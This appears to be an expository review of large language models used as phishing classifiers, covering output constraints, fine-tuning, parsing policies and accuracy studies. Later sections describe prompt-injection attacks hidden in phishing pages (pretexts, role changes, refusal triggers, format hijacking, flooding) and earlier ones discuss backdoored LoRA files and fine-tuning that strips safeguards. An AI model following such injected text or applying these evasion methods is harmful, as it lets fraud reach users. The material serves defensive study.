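# Adversarial fine-tuning and output constraints in language-model classifiers

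## Language models as phishing classifiers

Phishing is fraud in which the sender of a message poses as a bank, an employer or another trusted party to get a password, a payment or a click on a malicious link. Email filters have been used to separate such messages from ordinary mail for over two decades. In recent years, researchers have begun using large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, for this task. A model used this way is a classifier, which must give each email one label from a short fixed list. This list, the label set, may contain only "phishing" and "legitimate". An output constraint is any rule or mechanism meant to keep the model's answer inside the label set. Language models generate free text by default, so the constraint has to be added through an instruction, further training, or a change to the software around the model.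 Any of these can fail, and how they fail depends a good deal on whether the attacker can retrain the model or can only send it an email.

### One email through the detector

An email from a "Parcel Desk" might say that a delivery is on hold and ask the recipient to pay a £1.95 fee through a link, which leads to a page that collects card numbers.

Before an email reaches an inbox, a program copies its text into a prompt, which is all the text the model receives as input. The prompt also tells the model how to respond. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues, 2026) told its models to classify each email as "SPAM" or "LEGIT" and to give only that word. *JEV vs. LLMs* (Malik, Ahmad and Khalid, 2026) asked for the label, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a short reason, on three separate lines. In both cases, the model receives the sender's text alongside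 its instructions, so a sender can attempt prompt injection by hiding instructions in the email for the model to follow.

The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. For the parcel email it might give 0.70 to "phishing", 0.25 to "legitimate" and the remaining 0.05 to everything else, such as "This", "I" or a quotation mark. The label mass here is 0.95: the total probability that the model gives to the allowed labels before anything restricts its choice. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces an end marker or hits a length limit. Malik and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random the pick is, to 0, so that the most probable token wins. If a label takes several tokens t₁ to tₙ, its probability given the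 prompt x is a product:

p(label | x) = p(t₁ | x) · p(t₂ | x, t₁) · … · p(tₙ | x, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The instruction makes the labels likely, but the model can still produce other text, which has the remaining 0.05 probability. Two stronger mechanisms prevent this. Constrained decoding blocks every token that cannot lead to an allowed answer, and a classification head is a final layer that returns one score per label instead of text.

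A second program then reads the generated text and acts on it. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026), the model answers 1 to proceed with the links in an email or 0 to block them. *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) tested email assistants that could report, archive, ignore, unsubscribe, reply, follow up, click a link or provide information. With such an assistant, no employee checks the action first, so a wrong answer can cause harm directly.

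### Reading a label, and two ways to fail

Write Y for the label set and T for the set of all texts that a model could generate. The reader function

r : T → Y ∪ {no label}

maps every possible text either to one label or to "no label". If m(x) is the text that the model generates for email x, the detector's answer is r(m(x)).

Published detectors differ in r. Bobe and colleagues convert the text to capitals, strip the surrounding spaces and check whether it begins with one of the two labels. Malik and colleagues look for the line that starts with "LABEL". If it is missing, they use whichever of "phishing" or "legitimate" appears first in the text, and they count the text as unknown only if it contains neither word. Nasution, Monika and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking 21 Open-Source Large Language Models for Phishing Link Detection*, search for keywords, including "safe", and apply simple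 rules to wordy answers.

Suppose a model's entire output for a harmless newsletter is "This does not look like phishing." The strict parser returns no label, while the fallback rule of Malik and colleagues returns "phishing", the opposite of what the sentence means. Part of a model's apparent error can therefore come from the parsing code.

Let y\*(x) be the correct label for x. If r(m(x)) is "no label", the detector has produced off-label output. If r(m(x)) is in Y but differs from y\*(x), it has produced a false label. Every failure is one or the other, but the choice of r affects which type a failure counts as, as the newsletter shows.

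For the parcel email, off-label output could be a refusal to discuss a message about card payments, with neither label in it. Nasution and colleagues describe an earlier study in which GPT-3.5 refused to classify one or two web addresses because of its content filter. A false label would be the single word "legitimate". The operator can count off-label outputs, run the model again or pass the email to a person, but a false label looks exactly like a correct answer, so the email goes to the inbox. Off-label output is harmless only if the surrounding program handles it sensibly. If the program delivers emails when it cannot read the model's output, a refusal lets the phishing email through just as "legitimate" would. If it quarantines them instead, enough refusals will stop the company's mail.

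Restricting a classifier to a fixed set of labels does not stop it from choosing the wrong one. In *Antares-Smaug*, Khan and P (2026) tested Laya, an open model that generates no text and only returns a probability for each option its caller lists, so it cannot answer outside that list. On 566 unaltered test items, the released version chose a wrong option about a quarter of the time.

Benchmark scores often blur the two failures. The usual measures are recall (the share of phishing that the detector catches), precision (the share of its phishing flags that are right) and F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Nasution and colleagues ran 21 open models on 1,000 web addresses, half of them phishing. When they asked for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict, the F1 of Mistral Small 24B fell from 88.3% to 7.0%. They suspect that models in this condition skipped the final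 answer or confused the parser, which would make it mostly off-label output, but a model that called nearly every phishing address legitimate would get much the same score. Llama 3 70B fell from 89.5% to 69.9% under the same prompt, and there the pattern is clearer. Recall stayed high while precision dropped, so the model was calling most things phishing. (Answering "phishing" every time would score 66.7% on that test.)

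A detector's reported accuracy also depends on how a study scores unreadable answers. Bobe and colleagues count them as wrong. Malik and colleagues leave them out of the score, as do Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025) in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*. If a detector gives 900 correct labels, 50 wrong labels and 50 unreadable answers on 1,000 emails, its accuracy is 90% under the first rule and 94.7% under the second.

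### Fine-tuning, LoRA and a phrase with two meanings

Unlike prompting, fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training. The trainer takes a smaller set of examples, each an email x with a recorded label y, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss −log p(y | x), which makes the recorded label more probable. The loss is computed the same way whether or not y is correct, so fine-tuning also trains the model on any wrong labels in the set.

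Many of the phishing experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights frozen. Where the model would multiply an input x by a weight matrix W₀, LoRA adds a second term:

h = W₀x + BAx

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B is d × r and A is r × k, with a rank r much smaller than d or k. Training changes only A and B. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 16, it adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or less than 1%. Bobe and colleagues used this rank, attached the small matrices to two parts of the model's attention mechanism (the query and value projections), and compressed the frozen weights to 4 bits each. Training produces a small file that anyone can add to a copy of the original model, so LoRA files are easy to share.

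"Adversarial fine-tuning" has two opposite meanings in the literature. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, use it for an attack in which somebody fine-tunes a model on data chosen to remove its safeguards. Khan and P use it for a defence. They inserted attack text into copies of their training examples, kept the correct labels and trained Laya on the result. *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (2026) also uses it for a defence, in this case LoRA training on disguised versions of insecure code still labelled "vulnerable". Others call the defence adversarial training. In *Every Character Counts* (2025), for example, adversarial training means adding altered copies of 40% of the phishing emails to the training set.

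The attack and the defence use the same training method but different labels. Suppose a few letters in the parcel email are swapped for look-alikes. Training the model on this email with the label "phishing" should make it harder to fool, while training it with the label "legitimate" teaches it to let the email through. From here on, "adversarial fine-tuning" means the attack and "adversarial training" means the defence.

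### Who can change the weights

Someone who contributes training data controls only the examples they contribute. This could be an employee who reports suspicious emails or a stranger who uploads a labelled collection. Some researchers use collections without knowing their history. Malik and colleagues took their 1,500 emails from an individual's upload to Kaggle, a data-sharing site, and had no documentation of how the emails were labelled. They used the collection only to test models, but if they had trained on it, the uploader would have influenced the models' weights.

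A customer of a fine-tuning service supplies the entire dataset, and the provider trains and hosts the model. The customer therefore never holds the weights, while the provider can read the data and compare the model before and after training. Egler and colleagues trained models through OpenAI's service to study attackers with this kind of access. Their attackers want harmful answers from a general assistant. A contractor who wanted to sabotage a client's phishing filter would have the same access but a different aim, so evidence about one attacker applies only partly to the other.

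Distributors of weights or LoRA files have the most control, because they choose the data, the settings and when to stop training, while the person who downloads the file sees only numbers. They could plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. *Paladin* (2025) considers malicious vendors who fine-tune an open model with LoRA, and finds that targeted training easily bypasses Llama 3's built-in defences. Those vendors sell help with writing phishing emails, so the finding concerns models that stop refusing requests rather than classifiers that mislabel emails.

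An owner who retrains a model in good faith, say on last month's mail, can still weaken its safeguards by accident. Egler and colleagues found that harmless data can have this effect, and such cases were among the hardest for their detection method to classify.

A phisher has none of this access. In the threat model of Hasan and colleagues, the phisher can write anything, including hidden instructions, false context and text in another language, but reaches the model only through the email. Litvak adds that the phisher can register a domain so that the sender's address and the link match. However, if the owner retrains on incoming mail, the phisher's emails end up in the training data, though usually somebody else picks their labels.

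### Accuracy before any attack

Language models detect nearly all phishing emails in old public collections. Tan and colleagues gave six assistants, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, phishing emails from corpora that mostly date from the 2000s, and all six detected every email. These results are a poor baseline because they are a poor guide to performance on other phishing emails. When the researchers generated emails using what they had learned about persuading such assistants, four of nine other models detected fewer than 10% of them.

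The language models that Malik and colleagues tested scored lower, with 73% to 79% accuracy, possibly because their input was limited rather than because the models were weak. They saw only fields such as the sender, the subject line and a count of spelling errors, not the body of the email.

A phishing classifier's results depend on the mix of mail as well as on the model. Suppose a detector catches 95% of phishing and wrongly flags 5% of legitimate mail. Its flags are right 95% of the time when half the emails are phishing, but only 68% of the time when a tenth are. Hasan and colleagues measured GPT-4o at 95% accuracy on a balanced set, but the same prompt gave an F1 of 0.70 on a set where 10% of the emails were phishing. A shorter prompt raised the F1 to 0.86, though both F1 scores are rough because the second set had only 20 phishing emails.

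The wording of the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model, can affect phishing detection more than other factors. Litvak tested 11 models with 10 system prompts on 2,000 synthetic emails. GPT-4o-mini missed under 1% of the phishing emails with a security-first prompt and 97% with one that stressed efficiency. The best prompts reached 93.7% recall with 3.8% false alarms, helped by a test set in which nearly all legitimate emails had matching sender and link domains.

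Prompted models now score above 0.9 on F1 when classifying web addresses alone. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Zero-shot and Few-shot Phishing URL Detection* (2026) reports such scores for three commercial models given a few worked examples. In *Eliciting Least-to-Most Reasoning for Phishing URL Detection*, Trikilis and Rashid (2026) prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash to work through a series of sub-questions, and it scored 0.96. A small model trained on labelled addresses scored 0.99.

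Fine-tuning helps some models much more than others. On a mix of three email collections, Bobe and colleagues raised the F1 of Gemma 2 9B from 0.50 to 0.91, but that of Llama 3.1 8B only from 0.59 to 0.66. Because they counted any output that didn't match a label as wrong, some of these gains may come from models learning to answer in the right format rather than to recognise phishing.

Larger models offer little advantage in detecting phishing. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability* (Kuikel, Piplai and Aggarwal, 2025) found that BERT, a small model from 2018, classified emails more accurately than Llama 3 8B. However, the phishing and legitimate emails came from two different archives, so a model could score well just by telling the archives apart. On phishing web pages, *PhishLang* (Saha Roy and Nilizadeh) found that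 the much smaller MobileBERT matched Llama 2 7B's F1 score and took 0.4 seconds per page, compared with 34 seconds for Llama.

Test scores are also a poor predictor of performance on new kinds of email. In *AURA*, Berjawi, Fahs and Khatoun (2026) combined a link classifier with a LoRA-tuned DistilBERT, and the system's F1 fell by only about four points on two unseen real-world collections. But the first model in *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification* (2026) caught 98.6% of the phishing in its ordinary test set and only 0.8% of a held-out set of real phishing. Redesigning the training data raised the second figure to 87.3%.

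| Source | Model | Test data | Score without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Six prompted assistants | Public email corpora | 100% of phishing detected |
| Hasan and colleagues | GPT-4o; Claude Sonnet 4; Grok-3 (prompted) | 2,000 emails, half phishing | Accuracy 95%; 94%; 88% |
| Malik and colleagues | Nemotron 3 Ultra; Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite; Llama 4 Maverick (prompted) | 1,500 emails, metadata only | Accuracy 78.9%; 76.2%; 72.8% |
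| Nasution and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B (prompted) | 1,000 web addresses | F1 0.91 |
| Bobe and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B; Mistral; Llama 3.1 8B (fine-tuned) | Three email collections combined | F1 0.91; 0.84; 0.66 |
| Kuikel and colleagues | BERT; Llama 3 8B; Llama 2 7B (fine-tuned) | Nazario and Enron emails | Accuracy 98.6%; 93.3%; 90.9% |
| Berjawi and colleagues | DistilBERT with a link classifier (fine-tuned) | Own test set; two unseen collections | F1 0.99; 0.95 and 0.94 |
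| Saha Roy and Nilizadeh | MobileBERT; Llama 2 7B (fine-tuned) | Phishing web pages | F1 0.96; 0.96 |

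## Ways to restrict the answer to a fixed set of labels

The scores above all depend on getting a readable label out of the model. Developers have six main ways to limit the answer to a fixed set of labels, and they differ mostly in whether the rule is in the prompt, the model's weights or the software around the model. Retraining the model can remove a rule in the prompt or the weights. If the rule is in the software, retraining can still change which label comes out but can't remove the rule.

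### Instructions and trained formats

The simplest way is to tell the model in the prompt which labels it may use. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) tested models on film reviews and told them to return exactly one word, "Positive" or "Negative", with no explanation or punctuation. Such an instruction is only text in the prompt, and the model follows it because earlier training made it likely to follow instructions. Fine-tuning that weakens this tendency therefore makes the instruction less effective, even if the prompt stays the same.

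Labelled examples in the prompt make the instruction more reliable. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B between 50 and 3,000 examples of a task with 151 possible labels. Accuracy levelled off fairly early, but the number of invalid labels kept falling with more examples. Part of the early gain in accuracy probably came from the models learning the label names rather than getting better at telling the categories apart.

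A developer can also teach the model the format through fine-tuning. If every training example ends in "phishing" or "legitimate", fine-tuning moves nearly all of the model's probability onto those two words, and the instruction to use them becomes almost unnecessary. This works well in ordinary use, but further fine-tuning on other kinds of output can undo it by lowering the total probability of the two labels, as a later section explains. With LoRA, the learned format is stored in small added matrices, so replacing the file that holds them is enough to lose it.

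### Comparing the probabilities of the labels

The software can calculate the probability of each allowed label and return the most probable one, without having the model generate text. Kasa, Goel and colleagues (2024) did this with a fine-tuned GPT-2 in *Exploring Ordinality in Text Classification*, because the labels the model generated could fall outside the set.

To turn the results into probabilities that add up to 1, the software divides each one by the label mass M(x):

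q(y | x) = p(y | x) / M(x), where M(x) = Σ p(y′ | x) over all labels y′ in Y

The division keeps the ratio between any two labels' probabilities the same. *AdapTrack* (2025) sets the same goal for restricted output in general, which is that valid answers should keep the relative probabilities the model gave them.

The rule sits in the calling code, so no change of weights can produce an off-label answer. However, the division also discards information. Suppose that for some email the model gives

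p(phishing) = 0.005 and p(legitimate) = 0.015.

The label mass is 0.02, so q(phishing) = 0.005 / 0.02 = 25% and q(legitimate) = 0.015 / 0.02 = 75%. The detector reports "legitimate, 75%", which looks fairly confident. It would report the same thing if the model had given the two labels probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75. But here the model gave 98% of the probability to other text, which could include a refusal or "This email is a scam", the opposite of the reported label.

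Label mass can also be low simply because the software looks up only one spelling of a label. "Phishing" with a capital letter is usually a different token from "phishing", and so is the same word with a space in front. The label mass can then be tiny even when the model would have given a good answer.

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) measures how far a restriction moves the model's output using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For the formula above, the divergence is −log M(x). With natural logarithms, this is about 0.05 when the label mass is 0.95 and about 3.9 when it is 0.02. An operator who records M(x) before dividing, rather than only q, can therefore see which answers the restriction largely created.

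Labels that take several tokens raise another problem, because the result can depend on how the token probabilities are combined. Suppose "phishing" is one token with probability 0.30, while "legitimate" is two tokens with probability 0.5 each. Multiplying the probabilities gives "legitimate" 0.25, so "phishing" wins. Taking their geometric mean gives "legitimate" 0.5, so "legitimate" wins. Kasa and colleagues note that comparing labels of different lengths would need some normalisation of this kind, and they avoided it by renaming their labels to simple words that the model reads as one token each. The probability in the formula is the raw product, so a detector that normalises for length calculates a different quantity.

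Renaming labels seems to lower performance only slightly if the model trains on the new names. Kasa and colleagues tested an extreme case with Llama 7B, replacing meaningful labels with unrelated words such as "cat" and "lion". Across three datasets, its F1 was 0.3 to 2.3 points lower than with meaningful labels. The choice of words made more difference for smaller models with little training data.

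### Classification heads

A classification head multiplies the model's final internal vector by a small matrix with one row per label, so a matrix with two rows always produces two scores. Bertsch and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with a classification head and point out that it cannot produce invalid outputs. Before training, they filled each row of the matrix by copying the row for the label's first token from the model's existing output layer. This gave a better start than random numbers when training examples were scarce, but the advantage became negligible with more data.

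Retraining can change the two scores to any value but can't add a third answer. A supplier who provides the whole model may also be able to change which label each score gets, because the list that matches scores to label names often comes in a settings file alongside the weights. Swapping the two names in that file would mislabel every correct answer without any training.

Heads are fast but inflexible. *Multi-Label Topic Assignment via LLM Distillation* (Kasliwal and Singh, 2026) compares them with models that generate labels as text, on product reviews and on messages between buyers and sellers in an online marketplace. DeBERTa-V3, a 186-million-parameter model with a head, took 58 milliseconds per item, while an 8-billion-parameter generator took 241. On reviews, the average F1 was 0.70 for the head, 0.65 for a 1-billion-parameter generator, and 0.80 for the larger generator. When the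 researchers expanded the list of message topics from 10 to 112, the head's F1 fell by 36% and the larger generator's by 0.2%.

Some of this gap surely comes from differences in model size rather than in how the models answer. A phishing filter also has only two fixed labels, so it gains little from a method that handles 112 labels well. The comparison is therefore a weaker argument against classification heads for this task than it appears.

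### Blocking tokens during generation

Constrained decoding lets the model write, but a program called a checker reads the text so far at each step and decides which tokens to block, as *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes. Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, write this as an operation on the logits, the raw scores that the software converts into probabilities. If A is the set of tokens that the checker permits and ℓ(v) is the logit of token v, the new probability is

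q(v | text so far) = exp(ℓ(v)) / Σ exp(ℓ(w)) over all w in A

for tokens in A, and 0 for all others. In practice the software adds −∞ to the logits of the forbidden tokens. Bertsch and colleagues instead added a large constant to the permitted ones, which has nearly the same effect. They noted in 2024 that this was generally impossible for models behind an API, where the customer sends text and gets text back. Such a customer needs the provider to offer the feature.

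The checker is simple for a short list of labels, but it has to work with tokens rather than words. A model might produce "phishing" as one token, or as "ph" followed by "ishing". In the second case, the checker has to allow "ph" first and then only tokens that complete the word. For large formats such as programming languages, this mismatch between tokens and words is the main difficulty.

Alpay and Senturk prove that every finished answer is valid. The checker permits a token only if the text can still be completed into a valid answer, and it permits the end marker only when the text is already a complete answer. The proof does not depend on the model's weights, so it still holds after retraining.

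Constrained decoding guarantees a valid label only if the model finishes its answer. Many developers ask for a record in JSON, a common format for structured data, with a free-text "reason" field before the "answer" field. Constrained decoding has to allow nearly any text in the reason, so a model can keep writing until it hits the length limit and never reach the answer. This probably explains why, in tests by Nguyen and colleagues on a set of maths word problems, Qwen3.5-2B produced a readable record only 88.4% of the time with constrained decoding. When a separate step asked for the answer field alone, every model tested reached 100%. Someone who retrained a model to ramble could presumably cause off-label output in the same way, unless the developer limited the length of the reason or left it out.

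### Blocking tokens is not the same as comparing labels

Constrained decoding and whole-label comparison can give opposite answers for the same model and the same email. Suppose the label set is "phishing" and "not phishing", and the model gives these probabilities to its possible outputs:

- "phishing": 0.4
- "not phishing": 0.1
- "not sure": 0.5

Comparing whole labels is straightforward. The label mass is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, so "phishing" gets 0.4 / 0.5 = 80%.

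If the checker blocks tokens one step at a time and the software always takes the most probable one that remains, the detector can return the less probable label. The first token is "phishing" with probability 0.4, or "not" with probability 0.6 (0.1 from "not phishing" plus 0.5 from "not sure"). Both can begin an allowed label, so the checker blocks neither, and the software picks "not". At the second step, "sure" is five times as probable as "phishing", but no allowed label begins with "not sure", so the checker blocks it. The detector therefore answers "not phishing", which had probability 0.1, instead of "phishing", which had probability 0.4.

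Random sampling doesn't solve this, because it would give "not phishing" 60% of the time, compared with 20% under the formula. Alpay and Senturk use a similar example to prove that the two methods differ. The first token in their example has probability 0.4 under blocking but about 0.06 when they condition on the whole answer being valid. According to *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024), the problem arises because blocking fixes the start of an answer even if the most probable ways to continue it are forbidden. This raises the probability of improbable answers, and the effect compounds in longer outputs.

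An easy fix for a phishing filter is to choose labels that start differently. If "not phishing" is renamed "legitimate" and the probabilities stay the same, the checker blocks "not" at the first step and "phishing" wins with 80%. Even with one-word labels, the result can differ slightly from the model's unrestricted answer, because "phishing" could be the start of "phishing is unlikely here", which the checker would cut off after the first word.

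### Checking the finished output

The last method checks the model's output after generation. A schema is a machine-readable description of an acceptable record, for example one with a single field called "label" whose value must be "phishing" or "legitimate". A validator compares the output with the schema and rejects anything that doesn't fit. InjectDefuser, a defence covered in the next section, includes a validator. The receiving program enforces the rule, so changes to the model's weights can't alter it. But a validator can't supply a missing label. It only detects off-label output so that the program can handle it.

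How many answers a format check rejects depends on how strict it is. Nguyen and colleagues counted a correct JSON record as a failure if the model had wrapped it in a Markdown code fence, the row of backticks that chat models often put around code. Under these strict rules, Gemma 2 9B produced a readable record for only 0.2% of the maths problems, and its accuracy rounded to zero. With constrained decoding and a schema that required a whole number, accuracy rose to 86.7%, which shows that the model could already do the maths.

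Other developers repair the output instead of rejecting it. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "Happy" when the list of allowed emotions contains "Joy" but not "Happy". Kasliwal and Singh map common off-list answers like this to the allowed label with the closest meaning, and discard others. That is sensible for emotions and marketplace topics. It is riskier in a phishing filter with two labels, because an answer such as "suspicious" or "advertising" doesn't clearly match either one, and the repair could hide a visible error by turning it into a false label.

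Whoever writes the schema must be trusted, since a schema that leaves out the correct label makes a correct answer impossible.

### How often models leave the label set without an attack

Fine-tuned models rarely produce labels outside the set they were given. Kasliwal and Singh tested three on 39,172 cases, with 112 topics as the label set and no constrained decoding. The 8-billion-parameter model gave at least one label from outside the set in 100 cases (0.26%), the 4-billion model in 54 (0.14%) and the 1-billion model in 42 (0.11%), so larger models made this error slightly more often in this test. Most of the invalid labels looked like real topics. For example, "shipping-issue" and "return-issue" combine familiar parts into labels that weren't on the list. With only two labels there are fewer parts to recombine, so a fine-tuned phishing classifier might well do better, but its errors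 could also take a different form, such as refusals.

Models that rely on the prompt alone can do much worse. In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026) asked eight small models to sort threats to 5G phone networks into the six categories of STRIDE, a standard scheme for security threats: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. A threat could belong to several categories, and the prompt told the models to list only those that applied.

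The researchers tried each model with and without worked examples and, where possible, with and without its chat template, the set of markers that separates instructions from the user's text. When the software always picked the most probable token, the rate of invalid output ranged from 0% to 67% depending on the setup. Each setup had only six outputs, so the individual rates mean little. Adding the setups together by model size gives a clearer picture:

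| Model size | Invalid outputs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 10 of 36 | 28% |
| 3 billion parameters | 5 of 36 | 14% |
| 8 billion parameters | 1 of 84 | 1% |

With random sampling, each setup produced 60 outputs, and the share that were invalid ranged from 0% to 70%. Pourhanifeh and colleagues conclude that chat templates generally help a model keep to the format. The strongest evidence is from Foundation-Sec-8B, a model trained on security texts. When it was given worked examples, none of its outputs were invalid with its template, and 42% were invalid without it. But Llama 3.2 1B did worse with the template (70% invalid) than without it (17%), so the conclusion isn't reliable for very small models.

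These rates overstate how often the models answered outside the label set, because Pourhanifeh and colleagues also counted an answer as invalid if it contradicted itself, for instance by describing spoofing and then choosing "tampering". A parser would accept that answer as a valid label. The models were also small, and today's leading models would probably follow such a simple instruction far more often. None of the models ever answered that it couldn't decide, which is relevant to anyone designing a filter.

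Studies of phishing report the same kind of failure but give less detail. In *LLM-Powered Intent-Based Categorization of Phishing Emails* (2025), which tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Phi-4 and Qwen 7B, one model got the output format wrong on some tasks and scored 0% on them. *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?* (2025) tested models on websites and found that some phishing sites were labeled "uncertain" or "blocked". Models mostly answered "uncertain" because they had too little information to decide. An operator can make "uncertain" an allowed label so that the model can abstain, but must then decide how to handle those sites. "Blocked" presumably means that a provider's content filter stopped the request. Restricting the model's tokens can't help in that case, because the customer gets no model output.

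### What the restriction does to accuracy

Several earlier papers found that models reason worse when they have to answer in a strict format, and some blamed constrained decoding. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, for example, argues that blocking tokens distorts the model's output whenever the permitted tokens have low probability. In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues attributed the loss instead to changes in the prompt and the requested format, which earlier studies had often made when they turned on constrained decoding. When Nguyen and colleagues held both fixed across eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, constrained decoding maintained or improved accuracy.

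The researchers' closest test to phishing detection used the film reviews, which have two labels. They compared unrestricted output with output limited to "Positive" and "Negative", and with output limited to synonyms such as "Good", "Enjoyable", "Bad" and "Disappointing". In the synonym test, the prompt still asked for the original labels.

| Model | Accuracy with no restriction | Change with original labels only | Change with synonyms only |
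|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.6% | none | −5.6 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.6% | none | −9.2 points |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 89.6% | none | −8.8 points |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 94.6% | +0.2 points | −8.8 points |

Restricting the models to the labels in the prompt changed almost nothing, presumably because they were already giving those labels nearly every time. Restricting them to synonyms of those labels lowered their scores by 6 to 9 percentage points. A developer who asks for "phishing" in the prompt but writes a schema that permits only "malicious" could expect a drop of this kind.

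In the same study, ruling out impossible answers added as much as 17.4 points beyond the gain from enforcing the format. That gain came when Llama 3 8B had to join the last letters of four names, and the schema excluded many wrong answers by requiring exactly four letters. A phishing schema can't help in this way because it has to allow both labels for every email.

Nguyen and colleagues also prove that the restriction can't reduce expected accuracy if the schema allows the correct answer. At each step, blocking the other tokens divides the probability of the correct answer by the share of probability on permitted tokens. That share is never above 1, so the probability of the correct answer stays the same or rises. The argument is even simpler when the software always takes the most probable token. If the unrestricted output was already an allowed label, the most probable token at every step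 was permitted, so blocking the others changes nothing. The restriction therefore affects only the emails that would otherwise have produced off-label output.

This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it counts off-label output as wrong, so replacing that output with a false label doesn't lower accuracy. Suppose the email with probabilities of 0.005 and 0.015 really is phishing. If the software samples at random, the restriction raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.5% to 25%, but it also raises the chance of a false "legitimate" from 1.5% to 75%. Without the restriction, the output would almost always have been off-label, and the operator would have seen that something was wrong. The distortion that *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* describes is therefore real, and it matters more in a security filter than one would expect from the accuracy score.

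The format can lower scores far more than the blocking does. On the task with four names, using constrained decoding in both runs, Llama 3 8B scored 2% when it had to reason inside a JSON field and 71% when it could reason freely before giving a restricted answer. The free-then-restricted design added fewer than 15 tokens per answer. It could suit phishing detectors that reason step by step, such as the Mistral model tested by Nasution and colleagues. That model may have scored so badly because it left out its verdict. However, Nguyen and colleagues did not test phishing, and their film-review experiment was only preliminary.

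### When the program cannot read a label

Unless the restriction rules out every off-label output, the operator has to decide whether to deliver or hold the emails that get no label.

Suppose a company receives 10,000 emails, 1% of them phishing, and its model gives output outside the label set for 5% of emails, regardless of their content. That leaves 500 emails without a valid label, about 5 of them phishing. If the program lets all 500 through, those 5 reach employees. Holding them prevents this, but somebody then has to check 500 emails, about 495 of them harmless. A company might reasonably accept the 5 phishing emails, particularly if its model misses more than that by labeling them harmless.

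An attacker who can cause off-label output at will, for example by adding text that makes the model refuse, gets all 100 phishing emails through under the first policy. The second policy sends all 100 to review along with about 495 harmless emails, only 95 more in total than without the attacker. The attacker's remaining option is to send more of these emails than the reviewers can handle.

Even without an attacker, off-label output probably depends on an email's content. Fraud and suspicious links trigger refusals and content filters, and both are more common in phishing emails than in newsletters. If the model gave off-label output for 20% of phishing emails rather than 5%, the first policy would let 20 of every 100 through instead of 5.

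Developers can choose a policy for missing labels without noticing. Malik and colleagues record a phishing probability of 0.5 when they can't find a label in the model's answer. This does no harm in their study, because they leave those cases out of the score. But a mail program with the same default would deliver all such emails if it quarantined only those above 0.5, and quarantine them all if it also quarantined those at exactly 0.5.

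Running the model again is another common response, but at temperature 0 the same prompt will usually give the same output. A second attempt is more useful if it changes something. For instance, comparing the label probabilities instead of generating text always yields a label. Suppose this comparison is right for 80% of the phishing emails and 80% of the harmless ones among the 500 unread emails. One phishing email then gets through and the filter wrongly blocks 99 harmless ones, with no work for reviewers.

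An operator with access to the probabilities can combine the two approaches by accepting the restricted answer when the label mass is high and holding the email when it is low. With a threshold of 0.5, the parcel email from earlier, with a label mass of 0.95, would get its label automatically. The email with a label mass of 0.02 would go to a person instead of to the inbox as "legitimate, 75%". The check does not catch an email that causes the model to answer "legitimate" wrongly, because the label mass is still high.

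## How text inside a phishing page defeats the restriction

A phishing detector receives the operator's instructions and the suspicious page or email in one prompt, and it can't reliably distinguish between them. A phisher can exploit this with prompt injection, by adding text intended for the detector rather than the victim. The weights don't change, so the detector works normally again on the next page without such text. Fine-tuning does change the weights, so it can affect every email the detector reads afterwards.

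The phisher has to add the text without making victims suspicious. According to *Clouding the Mirror* (Koide, Nakano and Chiba, 2026), this is fairly easy because people and models take in different parts of a web page. Browsers don't display comments in the page's code, description tags or invisible elements, but a detector that reads the code receives all of them. A phisher can also put tiny print in the footer, use a text colour a few shades off the background, or place a message so late in the page title that the browser tab cuts it off.

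### What the added text does

Koide and colleagues wrote 25 messages of five types. They differ in how they make the detector fail:

| Type of attack | What the hidden text does | Intended failure | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretext | Presents the page as a training exercise, research project or design demo | False label | 5 |
| Role change | Asks the model to judge as a naive or hurried person, or as a weak or faulty AI | False label | 8 |
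| Safety trigger | Asks for violent, illegal or copyrighted material | Refusal or content-filter error | 4 |
| Format change | Asks for other field names, another record format or another language | Unreadable record | 5 |
| Flooding | Asks for encoded text or a full copy of the page | Overlong or malformed output | 3 |

A pretext offers an innocent explanation for signs of phishing, such as a copied logo on an unfamiliar domain. It need not contain any instructions, so telling the model to ignore instructions in the page may not be enough. The model can follow that rule and still be misled by the explanation.

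Format changes work differently, since the model may detect the phishing and still fail to report it. In one case, GPT-5 followed a request to answer as a police dog. It output a bark where the program expected "true" or "false", then added, in character, that the domain didn't belong to Microsoft and that the page was probably designed to steal passwords.

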